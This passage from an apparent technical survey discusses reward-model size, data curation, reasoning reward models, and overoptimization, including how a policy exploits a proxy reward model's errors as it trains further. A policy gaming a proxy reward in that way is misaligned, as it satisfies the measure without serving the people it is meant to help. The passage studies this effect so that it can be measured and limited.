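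The benefit also carried over to reinforcement learning. Two 72-billion-parameter reward models were trained on internal preference data, one with forum training and one without, and each was used to train a 32-billion-parameter policy. Forum training raised the policy's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on an internal code test, from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing, and by about one point on open questions. The internal tests follow Arena Hard's method, in which a language model judges the answers, and people may not share its preferences.

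### Curated data against size

Better data can let a small reward model overtake a much larger one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. (They are a different team from the one behind RM-Bench.) The selection had two stages:

1. Annotators checked a set of pairs under a strict protocol, with search engines and language models as aids. A reward model trained on other pairs was then tested on this set, and the researchers searched the pool for pairs similar to those it got wrong. Language models labeled these new pairs, guided by similar examples that people had checked. Eight rounds produced about 1 million pairs.
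2. The researchers then used the best reward model so far, along with one trained only on human-checked pairs, to decide which of the remaining pairs to keep. Language models relabeled pairs that the best reward model disagreed with.

This left 26 million pairs. The table compares the four models built on Qwen3 against INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that had the highest average among earlier open models. JudgeBench contains pairs of responses to difficult problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

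| Benchmark | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | INF-ORM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.2 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 95.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| PPE, human votes | 65.3 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 64.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 68.3 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 64.4 |
| RMB | 74.5 | 78.1 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 70.5 |
| RM-Bench | 74.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| JudgeBench | 67.6 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
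| Average | 70.9 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 73.8 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model beats INF-ORM on five of the seven benchmarks, including human votes. Within the series, where the training data are the same, accuracy on human votes rises with each increase in model size, gaining 5.3 points in total for a thirteenfold increase in parameters. Reliance on style also falls, with the gap between Easy and Hard comparisons on RM-Bench shrinking from 35.5 points in the smallest model to 21.8 in the largest. INF-ORM, despite its size, has a gap of 38 points. A larger base model therefore makes it easier for a reward model to learn to discount style, but it can learn this only from suitable training data.

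The choice of base model can matter as much as its size. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the same 26 million pairs averages 85.8, 6.5 points above the Qwen3 model of the same size. On human votes, the Llama model scores 77.3 and the Qwen3 model scores 70.6. Going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters within the Qwen3 series adds only 4.1 points to the average.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement came from selecting the data. In an earlier version of the pool, adding 12 million unselected pairs did not improve on their starting reward model, whereas adding selected pairs kept raising the score. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 selected pairs outscored the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a smaller test, selection by people raised the average score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for selection by language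 models alone.

These results show that more parameters can't make up for poor data, but not that small models are good enough. The labels came partly from strong language models, so the small model gained some of the larger models' ability through its training data. The pairs also came from more than 40 public datasets, which makes it harder to know how unfamiliar the benchmarks were. And the small models still lack knowledge. On RewardBench 2's factuality questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scores 65.8, compared with 79.8 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 74.1 for INF-ORM. Liu and colleagues expect larger base models to do better still, but left them out because of their cost.

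### Reasoning in place of parameters

A reward model can also do more computation for each response without starting from a larger base model. LatentRM, which Lee and colleagues built from a generator and a reward head, writes criteria and an assessment of each response before it scores any of them. The generator and the scoring model both start as copies of the same 4-billion-parameter network. The scoring model computes each response's score from the hidden state just before the point where the generator wrote its own score for that response. Training adjusts the scoring model to make the annotators' ranking more probable. The generator trains by reinforcement learning, with the log probability that the scoring model assigns to that ranking as its reward.

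The generator therefore learns to write whatever helps the scoring model, and the scores it writes don't need to be right. When they were wrong, the scoring model often still ranked the responses correctly.

LatentRM scored 82.8% on RM-Bench and 72.1% on PPE's correctness tests, about 7 and 6 points above the explicit model with the same base and training data. The RM-Bench gain comes entirely from comparisons where style doesn't favor the right answer. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 81.3% on Hard comparisons, where style favors the wrong answer, but fell from 86.7% to 83.5% on Easy ones, where style favors the right answer. The assessment seems to give the reward head direct evidence of correctness, so it relies less on style.

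These scores match or exceed those of several reward models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, though Lee and colleagues caution that differences in data and base models make the comparison indirect. Calling the models the same size also favors LatentRM, which needs far more computation to judge a response than a single pass through a 4-billion-parameter model because it runs two networks of that size and generates an assessment that can be thousands of tokens long. The 4-billion-parameter Skywork model, which generates no written assessment, scores 81.6% and 74.7% on the same two benchmarks. At this size, training on 26 million selected pairs and using written reasoning with 43,201 training examples lead to similar results. None of these experiments combines the two approaches.

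Additional reasoning, like the increase from 7 to 72 billion parameters, seems to help most where an answer can be checked. LatentRM scored 20 points higher than the explicit model on RM-Bench mathematics but only 2 points higher on code, and it scored 9 points lower on PPE's test of exact instructions. Both benchmarks mostly test correctness rather than taste. On held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, the study's closest measure of general preferences, Kendall's τ rose only from 0.649 to 0.662, and those labels came from GPT-4.

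### Larger reward models under optimization

The evidence so far mainly concerns ranking fixed responses. To test whether greater size also protects against overoptimization, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and scored its responses with the second. The two models' scores should rise together if the policy is improving, but diverge if it is exploiting errors specific to the first model.

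The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the first model gave higher scores than the second. Larger reward models were more robust. This is direct evidence that size helps, and the comparisons came from people. But the two reward models had similar base models and learned from the same kind of data, so they could share errors that the test would not reveal, as members of an ensemble can. The result shows that larger reward models make fewer errors specific to the half of the data they were trained on, but it is weaker evidence about errors they would learn from either half.

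Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model to measure the effect of the proxy reward model's size, keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. In their curve for best-of-n sampling, R(d) = d(α − βd), both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, which follows a different curve, one value of α fitted every proxy and only β changed. These patterns were regular enough to predict the highest gold score that a proxy of a given size would reach.

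Under the formula for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). A proxy with half the β and the same α would have a peak twice as high, at twice the distance d. That is four times the KL divergence, so developers could optimize much further before quality declined. Two proxies that differ only slightly in accuracy on ordinary responses could still have very different peaks, because β describes what happens far from the starting policy.

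### Comparisons, KL budget and proxy size

Gao and colleagues found a clear pattern for proxy size but a less regular one for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues set out to fill this gap. In their theory, M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL budget, the furthest that optimization may move the policy from its starting point. The attainable gain is limited by

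gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses, and p is the chance that a given response is suitable for a given prompt. The two limits have different origins:

- Very good responses are rare under the starting policy, so a policy that produces them often must have moved a long way from it. If rewards follow a normal distribution, a budget of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the rewards.
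- M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses, and on average no more than 2pM of these suit the prompt. The best of that many normally distributed rewards is, on average, at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

The smaller limit applies. If p is 0.01, the formula gives these upper limits:

| Comparisons | KL budget of 4 nats | KL budget of 9 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.83σ | 2.87σ |
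| 300,000 | 2.83σ | 4.17σ |

With 3,000 comparisons, raising the budget from 4 to 9 nats barely raises the limit, and with a budget of 4 nats, a hundred times more data doesn't raise it at all. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the budget K in line with log(pM), because a larger budget risks overoptimization and a smaller one leaves information in the comparisons unused.

The formula does not include the size of the proxy because the theory assumes that responses are independent, so a better base model cannot help. The closest term to generalization is p, since a response can be suitable for more than one prompt. Better pretrained features might act like a larger p if they let the model learn about more new responses from each comparison. A tenfold increase in p would then help as much as a tenfold increase in data, but the paper does not test this.

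The paper's experiments depend on a kind of generalization that its theory leaves out. Aouad and colleagues increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, then tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 newly sampled responses each. The proxies improved on these responses. Almost none of the exact responses can have appeared in a training comparison, so the improvement must come from features that the new responses share with the training responses.

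Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached and fitted different functions of M to it. The table shows the share of variation that three of these functions explain when the labels have no noise.

| Proxy | Square root of log M | log M | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 99.2% | 99.0% | 57.1% |
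| 4B | 97.2% | 96.3% or less | 47.6% |

For the larger proxy, the last two columns come from a second version of the experiment, which imitated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to responses with high proxy scores. In that version, log M explained 96.3% of the variation. The square root of log M was still the best of the functions tested at both larger sizes, but for the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well.

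These fits show little about the effect of size. Each curve has its own starting level and slope, so a good fit shows only that gains follow the same pattern in every proxy. Aouad and colleagues give no formula for how the gain depends on size. The poorer fit to M itself does suggest that the larger proxy's curve flattens sooner. The larger proxy may need fewer comparisons to reach most of its gain, as a model with better pretrained features should. It may also be reaching the limit of 8,192 responses, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats.

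### What a gold reward model leaves open

Both studies measure success by agreement with a gold reward model, so they can't show whether larger reward models predict human preferences better. A proxy is scored as correct when it reproduces the gold model's mistakes. For example, if the gold model overrates long answers, a larger proxy that learns this bias more exactly will look more accurate.

Aouad and colleagues' gold model is a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Nemotron series, but its size alone is no reason to trust it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an earlier Nemotron model of the same size scored 92.2% on RM-Bench's Easy comparisons but 47.8% on the Hard ones, and agreed with 64.2% of the human votes in PPE. The newer model may be better. However, larger base models can also have stronger leanings, as the widening gap between Llama's and Gemma's preferred answers suggests.

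Even without shared mistakes, closer agreement with a gold model may only slightly improve agreement with people. Suppose the gold model agrees with people on 65% of pairs, and the proxy differs from it at random. A proxy that agrees with the gold model on 90% of pairs will agree with people on 62%. Raising its agreement with the gold model to 95% raises its agreement with people only to 63.5%.

A gold model also gives the same response the same score every time, whereas annotators disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. Aouad and colleagues imitated this disagreement by drawing labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula. This changed 33.6% of the labels, and the curve kept its shape. But random changes average out with enough data, while a shared human preference for confident answers or a lasting disagreement between two groups of users would not.

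Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work. To test the effect of size this way, researchers would train reward models of several sizes from one family on the same human comparisons, optimize a policy against each, and have new people judge the responses at several stages of training. Bai and colleagues came closest by splitting their human data, but they used a second reward model instead of people to judge whether the policy had improved.
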